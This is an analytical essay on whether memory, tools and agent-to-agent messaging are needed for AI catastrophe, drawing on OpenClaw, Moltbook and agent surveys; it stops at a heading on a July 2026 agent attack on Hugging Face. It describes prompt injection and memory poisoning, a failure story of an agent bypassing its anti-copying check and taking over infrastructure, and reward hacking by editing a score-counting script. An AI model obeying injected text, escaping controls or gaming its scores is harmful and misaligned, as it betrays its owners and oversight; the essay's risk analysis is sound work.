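# Persistent memory, tool use and inter-agent communication as preconditions for AI catastrophe: an assessment

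## What is being claimed, and how do memory, tools and messages work in an AI agent?

The software developer Simon Willison describes AI agents as language models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards the goal. Tool access lets it run code, call online services, browse the web or change files, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information they store outside the model and can read again after a session has ended. Many exchange messages with other agents that run separately, which is called inter-agent communication.

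Some writers hold that an AI catastrophe would need persistent memory, tool use and inter-agent communication together. In the strict version of this claim, the three are preconditions, meaning that the catastrophe cannot happen without them. A milder version treats them as enabling factors, which only make it more likely. People often switch between the two versions, and evidence that would settle one often has no bearing on the other.

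### Where the idea came from

The claim has no single author. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which predates language-model agents, contains a precursor. Researchers were then asking whether they could avoid the danger by building only "tool AIs", specialised programs that pursue no goals of their own. The engineer Eric Drexler thought that an increasingly automated AI research process could become superhumanly intelligent without containing an agent. The review raises the concern that a system of tool AIs might acquire the properties of an agent even though every component is a specialised tool. If so, the danger can come from how the tools are combined, and someone who inspects them one at a time will miss it.

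In 2023 building such systems became a hobby. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source projects, ran language models in a loop and gave them stored notes and the ability to act. In a failure story from that period that starts from these projects, developers link thousands of specialised agents into a network, and one small group connects a self-improving agent to it. The agent's scores jump as soon as it can call on the other agents and on better models. It then acquires a tool for copying itself, treats the routine that should prevent copying as a bug, and gets around it with the help of an outside language model. The copies spread and compete until one agent controls most technical infrastructure. Memory, tools and messages each play an identifiable part in the plot, but so does an agent that successfully rewrites its own code for a long time, which the story's writers admitted was speculation.

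The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a more general argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a human. A computer that learned as well as a human would soon do better, because it can copy itself and read far faster, and engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligent, goal-driven system, which is potentially rogue unless its goals reliably include human well-being. He cites Auto-GPT as a demonstration that a language model with "little or no agency" can become goal-driven.

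Memory and communication play a small part in these accounts. Bengio mentions them as advantages of digital hardware, since copies of an AI could pool what each has learned. His conditions are intelligence, autonomy and badly chosen goals. David Wood's *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (2023) lists five conditions, and neither memory nor communication is among them. The software must be able to influence the real world, have access to mechanisms that can seriously harm people, operate in ways people may fail to understand, be able to anticipate and counter what humans do, and act quickly or stealthily enough to avoid being switched off in time. Tool access would satisfy the first condition, though Wood also counts psychological pressure on people as a form of influence.

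The three-part version gained ground in early 2026 as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, spread. Binns (2026) traces OpenClaw to a "weekend project" that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. A user then launched Moltbook, a social network for agents only. Willison had earlier described a "lethal trifecta" for agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks proposed persistent memory as a fourth element in its warning *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* took up that point and predicted that agents would create their own networks and learn from one another in spaces without humans. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, marvelled at 150,000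 agents "wired up via a global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad", each with its own context, tools and instructions (quoted in Practice Source's *When Bots Start Building Their Own Communities*).

That is close to the claim, but the trifecta is a theory of how attackers steal data. Memory makes the theft worse because attackers can store parts of an attack in separate files for an agent to combine later. Transformer's own examples of escalation were phishing and hijacked agents that attackers use as hacking tools, both far less severe than mass death. Gary Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, called the software a disaster waiting to happen. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, expected people to take bigger and bigger risks "until something terrible happens". That could mean something far short of catastrophe,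 so the claim needs a further argument, which has to start from how memory, tools and messages work.

### One pass through the loop

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a working agent as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which actions take effect, and U the user or institution that hands over authority. The harness, also called the agent framework, is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies instructions, tools and memory, and enforces limits. In an invented example, a small hotel has an agent that looks after its website.

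1. The framework puts together a text for the model: standing instructions, a list of tools, notes from earlier sessions, and the owner's request, which is to find out why the nightly backup fails. All of it must fit in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at one time.
2. The model produces text. Part of that text follows a fixed format which the framework recognises as a tool call, here a command to open the backup log. The model itself executes nothing.
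3. The framework checks the call against its limits, runs it and appends the result to the context. The log shows a full disk.
4. The framework calls the model again with the longer text. The model asks for a list of large files, then deletes a folder of old exports, then reruns the backup. This continues until the model gives a final answer or the framework reaches a limit on steps, time or money.
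5. Before it finishes, the agent writes a line to a memory file: backups fail when the disk is full, so delete old exports.
6. The session ends and the context is gone. The next night a new session begins with the same model, whose weights have not changed at all. The framework loads the memory file, and the model deletes the exports without investigating anything, because the note is now part of what it reads.
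7. The agent sends a message to a second agent, which keeps the hotel's accounts: exports older than a week will disappear. The message arrives as text in the second agent's context window.

A log, an old note and a message from another agent thus all enter the model's context window alongside the owner's instructions, and the model has no dependable way to tell which text has authority over it. Suppose an attacker inserts a line into the backup log that tells the reader to email the guest list to some address. If the agent treats that line as an instruction from its user and obeys, the attack is called a prompt injection. If the agent also copies the line into its notes, the attack outlasts the session, which is called memory poisoning. Palo Alto Networks found no enforceable boundary in OpenClaw between untrusted input and the reasoning that triggers its most powerful tools.

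The loop does not determine how long a model keeps trying, so one model might stop after two failures while another keeps going all night. This tendency is perseverance. Many sources call it "persistence", but it is a trait of the model's behaviour and has nothing to do with stored information. The loop also does not determine how the model succeeds. If the owner scores the agent by the number of successful backups, the agent might edit the script that counts them. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. A model's propensity is how likely it is to do such a thing when it is able to. An agent may have every feature in the list above and very little propensity to do harm with them.

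### Where information survives

Information can also outlast the window through compaction, which is more common than a memory file. When the window fills during a long task, the framework replaces the history with a summary, often written by the model itself, and the work continues from there. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that a summary can look good but omit the exact identifier or date that a later action needs.

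Memory files are the easiest form of memory to inspect because they are plain text that the framework loads at the start of a session. According to *OpenClaw (aka Clawdbot) and the AI Threshold Effect*, OpenClaw keeps separate files for personality, rules, memory and daily journals, and rebuilds its context from compressed summaries of earlier sessions. An owner who distrusts a note can delete it from the file.

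A searchable database is harder to oversee. It may hold many thousands of entries, and for each task the framework fetches the few that resemble the request. A false entry can stay unused for months until a request resembles it. Ding and colleagues also point out that deleting an entry often changes only the primary store, while summaries and embeddings (the numerical representations that make the search possible) keep its content.

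Changes outside the agent, such as the missing exports, a sent email or a script that runs every night, remain after the agent has lost all its notes. Zhu and Cai call this environmental persistence. Nobody lists it among a product's memory features, but an agent whose owner has switched off its memory can still find a half-finished script in a folder, work out what an earlier session was doing, and continue the work. Experimenters who want to compare agents with and without memory therefore have to wipe the environment too, because it would otherwise give the second group a form of memory.

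Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state that it accumulated before the current prompt. This includes a program that wakes once a day and reads its notes, but not one that runs continuously and resets after each request. If an agent resets, a designer can reason that its behaviour is acceptable because the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. That conclusion does not follow for an agent with stored state, because harmful text may have entered that state weeks earlier.

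### Durable permission

Zhu and Cai split "persistence" into six kinds: retained conversation, tasks that can pause and resume, memories of earlier encounters, stored skills, a changed environment, and lasting authority. Unlike the other five, lasting authority is a credential or right to act that stays valid between sessions without new human approval, such as a saved password, an access token for an email account, or a payment card on file. Ding and colleagues call such credentials "emphatically not memory".

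After the hotel owner finds and erases the bad note about exports, the password that let the agent delete files still works. The next session starts with an empty memory, but a single injected sentence can still get it to delete files. Memory changes what the model is likely to attempt, while permissions determine what the bank or file server will accept, whatever the reason for the request and whoever makes it, including a thief with the token. Conversely, an agent with perfect notes on how to wire money but no valid credential gets an error message.

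Permissions can also become outdated, because people grant them with current circumstances in mind. Zhu and Cai observe that a scheduled agent that can change live systems may later run into new policies, expired assumptions or people its actions did not affect before, and nothing prompts anyone to ask for permission again. They therefore want explicit renewal, revocation, budget limits and audit records.

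Memory can also stretch a permission that looked narrow. One of the cases in Ding and colleagues' survey concerns a preference for fast checkout. The user expresses it in small ways over many conversations, the agent stores it, and at some point it works as a licence to skip confirmation on a purchase. No single turn looks like a grant of new authority. Researchers have paid rather little attention to this side of things: of 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 72 dealt with what authorises a stored item to influence an action, and 27 offered any mechanism for rollback, that is, for undoing what bad state has caused. (They describe their collection as a scoped map and not a census, so the counts are good for proportions at best.)

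### Who is at the other end of a message

The simplest messaging happens within one job, when an agent starts several subagents, writes their instructions and reads their results. The agents have the same owner and usually the same framework. The worry is that they may share the same errors. Zhu and Cai note that copies of one model under different role names do not supply independent evidence, and a "critic" that reads the same misleading material as the agent it criticises does not provide an outside check.

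Agents with different owners need a common format for messages. Two open protocols for connecting agents are easily confused. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, links an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent, which Google announced in 2025, links one agent to another whose inner workings it cannot inspect. The first agent looks up a description of what the second offers, gives it a task, and follows the task through defined states, including one in which the second agent asks for more input. Neither protocol establishes that the other agent is competent, or that a task it marks as complete has achieved what the owner wanted.

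A set of agents that can access one another's messages forms an agent network, whether it has one owner or many. In an open network, no owner is in charge of the whole, and there may be no task or contract. On Moltbook, for example, an agent reads posts by thousands of others, and any post may contain an instruction, a useful trick or rubbish.

*personality self replicators*, an essay on OpenClaw-like agents, says it was hard to tell which Moltbook posts humans had faked, which they had prompted heavily, and which were more or less spontaneous. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests judging whether posts are real by looking for real causes and effects outside the conversation, which avoids the question of the agents' inner lives. Agents' complaints about their poor memory may be role-play, but they would have a real effect if the agents built software that fixed the problem and people added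 it to their own agents.

### One folder, two agents

Memory, tools and messages are harder for an owner to add or remove separately than the discussion so far has suggested. For example, two agents might process invoices for the same company. As a precaution, the company has switched off the memory feature in both and given neither a direct way to contact the other. But both can read and write files in the folder where the invoices are kept.

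The first agent has nearly filled its context window, so it saves a file recording that invoices 1 to 400 are done and that the payment service rejects any request without a department code. The next morning, a new session opens the folder, reads the file and starts at invoice 401, so the folder has worked as memory. At noon, the second agent opens the same file and begins to add department codes, so the folder has also carried a message between agents. The second agent then adds a note that code 12 gets through without a manager's approval, and the first agent reads it that evening.

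A shared store is any place that more than one agent can write to and read from, whether or not anyone intended it for that use. Tool access to such a place gives agents both a memory and a channel, even if nobody installed either. Designers also use shared stores deliberately. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) treats shared memory as a means of coordination alongside structured communication, and Ding and colleagues describe the message pool of MetaGPT, a framework in which agents post and subscribe to messages, as effectively shared state.

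The accidental version matters more for the claim. It means that memory, tools and messages are not independent, so their dangers cannot be assessed separately and added up. If an owner removes "communication" but leaves the folder, agents can still pass information through it. A single bad entry can also affect both later sessions and other agents. Ding and colleagues report work on such contagion, in which an evaluator's bias in shared records passed to later agents. They also sketch how failures can link up: a poisoned preference widens what the agent treats as permitted, which lets a stored credential set off a scheduled action with irreversible effects in the world.

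### What would count as a catastrophe

An irreversible effect can still be small. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of critical infrastructure across a country or more, or permanent loss of human control. This definition is close to Bengio's, which is harm to a large fraction of humans, but it also includes a national collapse of power or water with fewer deaths.

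Many harmful events fall below this threshold. Wood cites the Stuxnet worm, which made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme destroy themselves, and the WannaCry malware, which disabled hospital equipment around the world in 2017. Both did serious damage, and neither involved a language model. A rogue deployment (agents running on real computers without the knowledge or authority of those responsible for them) is not a catastrophe either, although it could be a step towards one. Since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, incidents and experiments can only provide evidence about the steps that might lead to one.

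### Three readings of the claim

The claim "You need memory, tools and messages for a catastrophe" may mean that the three are sufficient, so that any network of agents with all of them will cause one. This reading leaves out the model's ability and propensity to do harm. Hardly anyone defends it when it is stated so plainly, and OpenClaw agents have had all three since early 2026 without a catastrophe. An OpenClaw-like agent consists of about 50 kilobytes of text files plus a framework that anyone can download, so it could copy itself to another server without stealing a model's weights. The essay *personality self replicators* treats this danger as serious, but still calls such agents "not a likely existential threat" and compares them to computer viruses. Its author put the chance of serious harm from them in 2026 below 20%. Someone could revise the claim to say that the three suffice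 once the model is capable enough and inclined to do harm, but the risk would then depend mostly on the model. A test of the revised claim would keep the three features fixed and change the model.

If the claim is that all three features are necessary, then the probability of catastrophe is zero whenever one of them is missing. Regulators could therefore prevent catastrophe by banning whichever feature is easiest to ban. But a single credible route to catastrophe without one of the features would refute the claim. A reader, Nikos Helios, offered this kind of counterexample to Wood's list almost at once, replying that software might not need to anticipate human countermeasures because it could launch fifty plans together and succeed if humanity failed to stop one or two.

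Memory, tools and messages between agents are necessary for catastrophe only if nothing else can substitute for them. In Bengio's simplest scenario, a human who wants to destroy humanity uses a capable AI to find the means. That person can keep the notes and carry the messages. People can also substitute for a second agent. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can search for people, post a paid task and release the payment. A February 2026 preprint attributed 99 of 303 tasks posted there to automated channels. Claims of necessity can also lead people to dismiss the risk too quickly. Wood complains of critics who show that one assumption in the case for concern is doubtful and then dismiss the whole concern. Evidence that agents have bad memories would refute the case for concern only if memory really were necessary.

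The third reading is about amounts. It says that memory, tools and messages together raise the probability of catastrophe by more than the sum of their separate effects. Write p(none) for the probability when agents have none of the three features, p(memory), p(tools) and p(messages) when they have only one, and p(all) when they have all three. The claim is then

p(all) − p(none) > [p(memory) − p(none)] + [p(tools) − p(none)] + [p(messages) − p(none)].

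If memory, tools and messages were all strictly necessary for catastrophe, each alone would add no risk, and any risk from the combination would satisfy the inequality. The inequality could also hold if they were not all necessary, so disproving the necessity claim would not disprove this reading.

This condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate effects even if the features don't strengthen one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p(none) is 1 in 1,000 and that each of the three features alone doubles it. Adding the three separate increases to the baseline gives a total of 4 in 1,000. But if each feature doubles whatever risk is already there, the total is 8 in 1,000. A writer who means that the features strengthen one another's effects is claiming a total above 8 in 1,000, and should say so.

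*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect memory, tools and messages to have some effects together that they lack separately. It argues that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents with complementary skills in which no member is generally intelligent, much as a company can do what none of its employees could do alone. This argument concerns ability, though, and a more able group is dangerous only if it also does harm. The argument is also more about messages and tools than about memory.

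Direct evidence would come from an experiment with eight groups of agents, one for each possible combination of memory, tools and messages, including none, with the same model and task throughout. The groups with two features matter as much as the group with all three, because memory and tools together might account for all of the added risk and messages for none. Case studies cannot separate these effects. *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, documents eleven case studies, including unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another and a partial takeover of a system, but it does not show how the agents would have behaved with one feature fewer. Even the eight-group experiment would measure only a stand-in for catastrophe, such as how often agents break a rule or pass on a planted instruction, and someone would still have to argue that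 a higher rate of such failures means a higher risk of catastrophe.

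## Which systems combine all three today?

This section counts only the features that developers and owners provide on purpose. A strict inventory would be less useful because it would include almost every agent with access to files. Any two agents that can write to the same folder have a memory and a way to communicate. The main kinds of agent in use in late 2026 compare as follows.

| Kind of system | Persistent memory | Tool access | Standing permissions | Inter-agent communication | Scale | Who can stop it |
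|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude) | Facts about the user | Search, files, linked accounts | Linked accounts; approval for sensitive steps | Rare | No public count of agent use | User, provider |
| Coding agents with subagents (Claude Code, Codex) | Project notes | Files, commands, added tools | Ask first by default; users can waive this | Within one job | Claude Code: about 4% of public GitHub commits in early 2026 | User, provider |
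| Always-on personal agents (OpenClaw) | Yes | Potentially the whole machine | Broad and lasting | Through messaging apps and websites | Millions of downloads; running copies unknown | Owner; model provider if the model is hosted |
| Open agent networks (Moltbook) | Members' own, plus public posts | Members' own | Members' own | Open to all members | 175,036 agents seen, January to March 2026 | Each owner; the operator can close only the site |
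| Business agents (Copilot Studio, Agentforce) | Varies | Company systems | Often lasting, with automatic triggers | 6 of 13 indexed products support Agent2Agent | 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in 2026 | The company, sometimes only all agents at once |
| Laboratory fleets | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | About 30,000 at a time on one Anthropic platform | The laboratory |

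Personal agents such as OpenClaw are designed to have all three. Coding agents have them too, but they usually exchange messages only with agents working on the same job for the same owner. Consumer assistants mostly have no other agents to communicate with. Moltbook provides only the communication, and the agents that use it get their memory and tools from their owners' machines.

### Assistants and coding agents

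*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It records 45 fields for each agent, based on public information and correspondence with developers rather than experiments. Every agent has tool access, because the index includes only products that can write to a computer and reliably make at least three tool calls on their own. The share of agents with memory is harder to calculate than the share that support a protocol, because the index describes memory in words ("hierarchical markdown memory" for Anthropic's Claude Code, for example).

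Staufer and colleagues also grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Ordinary chat assistants stay at levels 1 to 3 because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next prompt. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. A user who sends a request to Perplexity's Comet, for example, cannot easily intervene until the agent finishes. The developers of 20 of the 30 agents document a way to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop control for four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, even though they run autonomously. These four may still have undocumented controls.

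ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can carry facts about a user from one conversation to the next. A user can also link an email or calendar account once and give the product standing permission to use it. The more capable versions have some added restrictions. ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a hosted virtual computer with limited network access and asks for approval before a checkout. These products have memory and tools but seldom exchange messages with other people's agents, so they are a large real-world example of the first two features without the third.

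Claude Code stores its notes in text files and can read files, run commands and use added tools. Like its main rivals, it can also divide a job among subagents. When it does, all three features are present, though one person owns every agent and can halt the work at any time. By default, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a command, and it can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. Users can switch to automatic approval, after which it takes many steps without asking.

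The analyst Dylan Patel estimated in early 2026 that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and projected that the share would exceed 20% by the end of the year. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the estimate in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, points out that it counts only commits labelled as Claude Code's, so the true share is higher. Commit counts do not measure how many agents ran or how often one agent directed others.

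### OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives one agent more powers than most products do. The investor Rahul Sood, whom thezvi quotes in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, listed them in early 2026: full command-line access to the machine, a browser logged in to the owner's accounts, the owner's files, email and calendar, memory across sessions, and the ability to message the owner unprompted. By default, its scheduled tasks check in every 30 minutes, so the agent can start work without being asked.

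Sood also noted that WhatsApp had no separate account type for bots, so an owner who connected OpenClaw connected a personal phone number, and every incoming message became input to the agent. Anyone who had the number could send text to the model. This exposed the agent to prompt injection and also let agents message each other without anyone building a separate channel.

Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made such channels more ordinary. In one of OpenClaw's own examples, a user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find out, and it searches the user's email for the receipt and replies to the brother. If the brother also has an agent that writes his messages, the two agents are corresponding over iMessage without any special protocol. The same release introduced shared cloud sessions, which let one person hand live work to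 another with the agent's context intact. Previously, adding a colleague meant losing that context. These sessions give people a shared store that their agents can also come to use.

Safety settings have not kept up everywhere. OpenClaw 2.0 includes a sandbox that limits what the agent can access, but owners have to turn it on themselves, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy*, a post on huizhou92's personal blog. OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups and a way for agents to discover installed skills.

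Nobody has published a reliable number of OpenClaw users. IBM's *OpenClaw* reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars when the agent first became famous. HotNews.ro's *Ce este OpenClaw, numele care stârnește entuziasm și temeri*, citing CNBC, gave more than 145,000 and added that active use was unclear. By May the community site OpenClaw News was reporting 368,000 stars and 12 million downloads. A star is a bookmark, and people can add one without installing the software. Downloads are a slightly better measure, but the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days before it paused to build version 2.0, so one user who updated often could account for dozens of them. The version 2.0 announcement gives the number of contributors, 933, but not the number of users. On this evidence, there could be a few hundred thousand running agents or millions.

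Nobody could stop all OpenClaw agents. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, contrasted OpenClaw with agents whose provider tightly controls the model, memory, tools and security. An OpenClaw owner assembles these from different places. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's provider can cut it off. Version 2.0 also accepts models that run on the owner's computer, and an agent using one can be shut down only by the owner or whoever controls the machine.

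Large companies now sell similar agents. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a short summary of a blog post by Theodor Dimache, lists products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and SpaceXAI alongside OpenClaw. It describes them as sharing dedicated computing, deep access to a user's accounts, scheduled work and, in some cases, the ability to spend money. SpaceXAI's version reportedly has a "chief-of-staff" bot that delegates to other bots. The summary is two steps removed from the companies, so its details need confirmation. If it is broadly right, a design that began as a weekend project became a standard product category within a year.

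### What the two protocols carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application use tools and data offered by a small program called a server. The server sends the application descriptions of these tools and data, and the application then sends requests and receives results. A tool's description includes its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts.

Agent2Agent instead carries tasks from one agent to another, and status reports and results back.

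Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 supported MCP, which connects agents to tools, and six supported Agent2Agent, which connects them to outside agents. All six were business platforms. Support doesn't establish use, since a company can buy a platform with Agent2Agent and never connect it to an outside agent. The Agent2Agent count also excludes informal routes, such as subagents, shared folders and phone numbers.

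MCP itself can be one of those routes. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute uses a classification of MCP tools that has one category for interaction with other agents and another for memory. An owner who thinks of MCP as "the tools protocol" may install all three features through it.

### 177,000 tools

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a large registry, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After filtering, which included using a language model to check that each entry was a real server, 19,388 remained. The model then sorted their tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Human validators agreed with this sorting in 81% of cases.

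Only 36% of the published tools change anything, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because developers adopted general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. These are harder to govern than narrow tools. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, but a browser tool can fetch either a needed document or malware, and a list of permitted tools cannot allow one and block the other.

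These percentages are based on installations, and Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data. Each installation counts once for every tool on the server, so installing a server with one popular tool for reading files and nine unused tools for changing them adds one to the tally for reading and nine to the tally for action. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out. The trend is probably large enough to hold despite these problems, but the 65% figure doesn't measure the share of agents' actual behaviour that changes the world.

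Stein judged the stakes of tools by matching them to occupations and using a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems. Finance is the exception because it has far more tools than its stakes would predict. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein also found tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones. However, tools for high-stakes jobs typically handle the less consequential parts of those jobs. A medical tool, for example, might process an image while a doctor still does the prescribing. Companies can build more dangerous tools privately, so the public collection sets only a lower bound and is unlikely to reveal tools that can access a power grid.

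AI systems increasingly help to write the tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude Code accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. Stein identified AI assistance from labels that coding agents leave in a project's history, so the figures miss code that developers pasted in from a chatbot. A label shows that a developer used an AI system, but not that an agent decided to expand its own capabilities, which would be much more worrying.

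Analysis tools, the group that includes memory, made up only 3.3% of downloads. That share is a poor measure of how many agents have memory, since frameworks such as OpenClaw supply it themselves. Public tools also appear early. An unofficial connection to Google Calendar was on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built their own into Claude and ChatGPT.

### Businesses

McKinsey's mid-2025 survey of 1,993 companies, which Staufer and colleagues cite, found that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them, up from 27% a year earlier. The two figures cover different groups of firms and different stages of adoption, so the lower one does not indicate a decline. Neither measures how many of the agents keep memory or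 exchange messages.

Business agents often need less permission when they act than consumer agents do. An employee sets the triggers and limits in advance, and an incoming email or a database change can then start the agent without human involvement. Stopping a single agent can be difficult because some platforms only let the company stop all of them or withdraw the deployment. But many of these agents can access only the company's own records, which Staufer and colleagues describe as a natural sandbox in the case of HubSpot's Breeze.

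In a business, an agent's persistent memory may simply be a case file. Ding and colleagues count a customer-support agent as always-on if it carries a case across many sessions and human operators. Such an agent can have persistent memory, access to customer accounts and a file that other agents read, though its owner may regard it as an ordinary help desk.

According to Stein, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), a survey of 306 practitioners, found that 68% of deployers restrict their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a human intervenes. The finding predates most of the always-on products of 2026. It also contrasts with the autonomy that vendors advertise and with how little they disclose about safety. The AI Agent Index website reports that developers of only four of the 13 most autonomous agents publish any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

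### How much Moltbook's agents interacted

Researchers have measured Moltbook far more closely than any other agent network because its posts were public. The site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. For *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments from the 61 days to 29 March 2026. These posts and comments came from 175,036 agents, about one-sixteenth of the number claimed.

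Ayan classed 62.8% of the posts as transactional, mainly short lines of machine-readable text that claim units of a digital token. A program outside the site reads these posts and credits the tokens, which agents with a linked wallet can claim as cryptocurrency. On 9 February, the busiest day for posts, 96% of posts were transactional. Only 8.2% of transactional posts received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language.

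Replies to replies were rare on Moltbook. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, found that 94.6% of posts received a comment but only 6.5% of comments received a reply. The average comment had a depth of 1.07, where 1 is a direct reply to the post. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examined 34,730 first-week threads with at least one comment and found that they had an average maximum depth of 1.38 and lasted under four minutes on average. Discussion threads among humans typically have a mean depth of 2 to 4.

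Ayan argues that earlier studies made the agents look less sociable than they were by mixing conversation with token claims. This is a fair criticism of figures for the whole period, but the mixing probably explains little about the first days. The token rush peaked more than a week later, and 94.6% of posts attracted a comment, so the site cannot have consisted mainly of token claims, which almost nobody answers.

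A few accounts produced much of the volume. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the median agent contributed four posts or comments, while the two most active contributed more than 900,000 each. In Ayan's data, 5 February alone accounts for 4.4 million comments, about 39% of all comments collected. Averages over such data reflect a few very active programs as much as the wider community.

*Form Without Function* suggests that the agents lacked predefined skills for deeper interaction. OpenClaw's schedule may also have contributed, because an agent that wakes every half hour will often miss a four-minute exchange. If either explanation is right, the shallowness came from software settings, and developers could change it without a better model. The early numbers don't establish a limit on what agents can do.

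The share of content that humans steered is unknown. Ayan could not tell whether an account was autonomous, directed by a human or simply operated by one, because the site did not verify this. According to TechRadar, CNBC reported that posting appeared to follow explicit human direction for each interaction. *Agents Unleashed* attributes posts to prompts, or to the descriptions that owners had written in their agents' default memory files. Posts that stem from these descriptions are harder to classify, because an owner might write "you are a rebellious philosopher" once and never look again. A month of posts about freedom would then have a human cause but no human supervision.

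The site's security was poor as well. Four days after the launch, journalists reported that a misconfigured database had exposed 1.5 million agent keys, more than 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Anyone with a key could impersonate its agent, so for a time even the name on a post was weak evidence of which agent had written it. The operators took the site offline, repaired the fault and reset the keys. Karpathy soon called the network "a dumpster fire", though he had marvelled at it earlier.

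Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr. AP's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had hired OpenClaw's creator the month before, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected personal agents to interact with one another to do useful things for people. By the time of the sale, posting had fallen from hundreds of thousands a day at its peak to the low tens of thousands. Ayan's measurements end less than three weeks later, so they do not show what became of the network under Meta.

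### Messaging without coordination, and the reverse

Agents can message each other as soon as a channel exists, but they coordinate only if one agent changes what it does because of another's message, in a way that serves a common aim. Moltbook provides plenty of evidence of messaging but little of coordination. Ayan found that comments resembled the posts above them more than chance would predict, but a language model that receives a post as input will usually write something on the same subject. The largest group of topics, 29% of the ordinary-language posts, concerned AI tools and agent coordination, but a model can easily write about coordination whether or not any took place.

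In the token rush, more than 100,000 agents did the same thing within weeks, with a real financial effect and hardly any communication between them, because their operators had configured them to take part. Agents can therefore act together on a large scale without communicating. A shared model could have a similar effect. Nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Stein notes that an alignment failure in a widely used model would affect every agent built on it. Inter-agent communication seems unnecessary for harms that require only that many agents make the same mistake at once.

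Low averages do not rule out coordination either. Two agents trying to cooperate might need only one useful exchange, which would not show up in averages over 11 million comments. *Form Without Function* records a thread 48 levels deep, and the exposed database contained private messages that studies of public posts could not cover. The data do rule out the idea that 150,000 agents were thinking together on a common scratchpad.

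### Fleets inside the laboratories

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one platform. The archive behind *Fast Response or Silence* lists 25,597 agents for Moltbook's first week, most of them idle at any given moment. A single company may therefore have more agents working at once than Moltbook, the most famous agent network, had in total when it became famous.

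The two best public inventories exclude such fleets by design. Staufer and colleagues include only products that the public can use, and Stein's collection contains only published tools. No comparable public figures exist for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Outsiders would learn little from a count alone, because 30,000 agents that each solve a separate problem and then disappear differ from 30,000 that read one another's notes. They would need to know which data stores the agents share, which credentials outlast a session, which agents can reach each other, and how quickly someone can halt them all.

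A laboratory is better placed to shut down its own agents than the public is to shut down OpenClaw, because it owns the machines, the model and the framework. But no one else can shut those agents down, and outsiders learn what they do only when the laboratory chooses to tell them or when something goes wrong. In July 2026, outsiders learned about one group of OpenAI's agents when the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

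## What did the three do together in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026?

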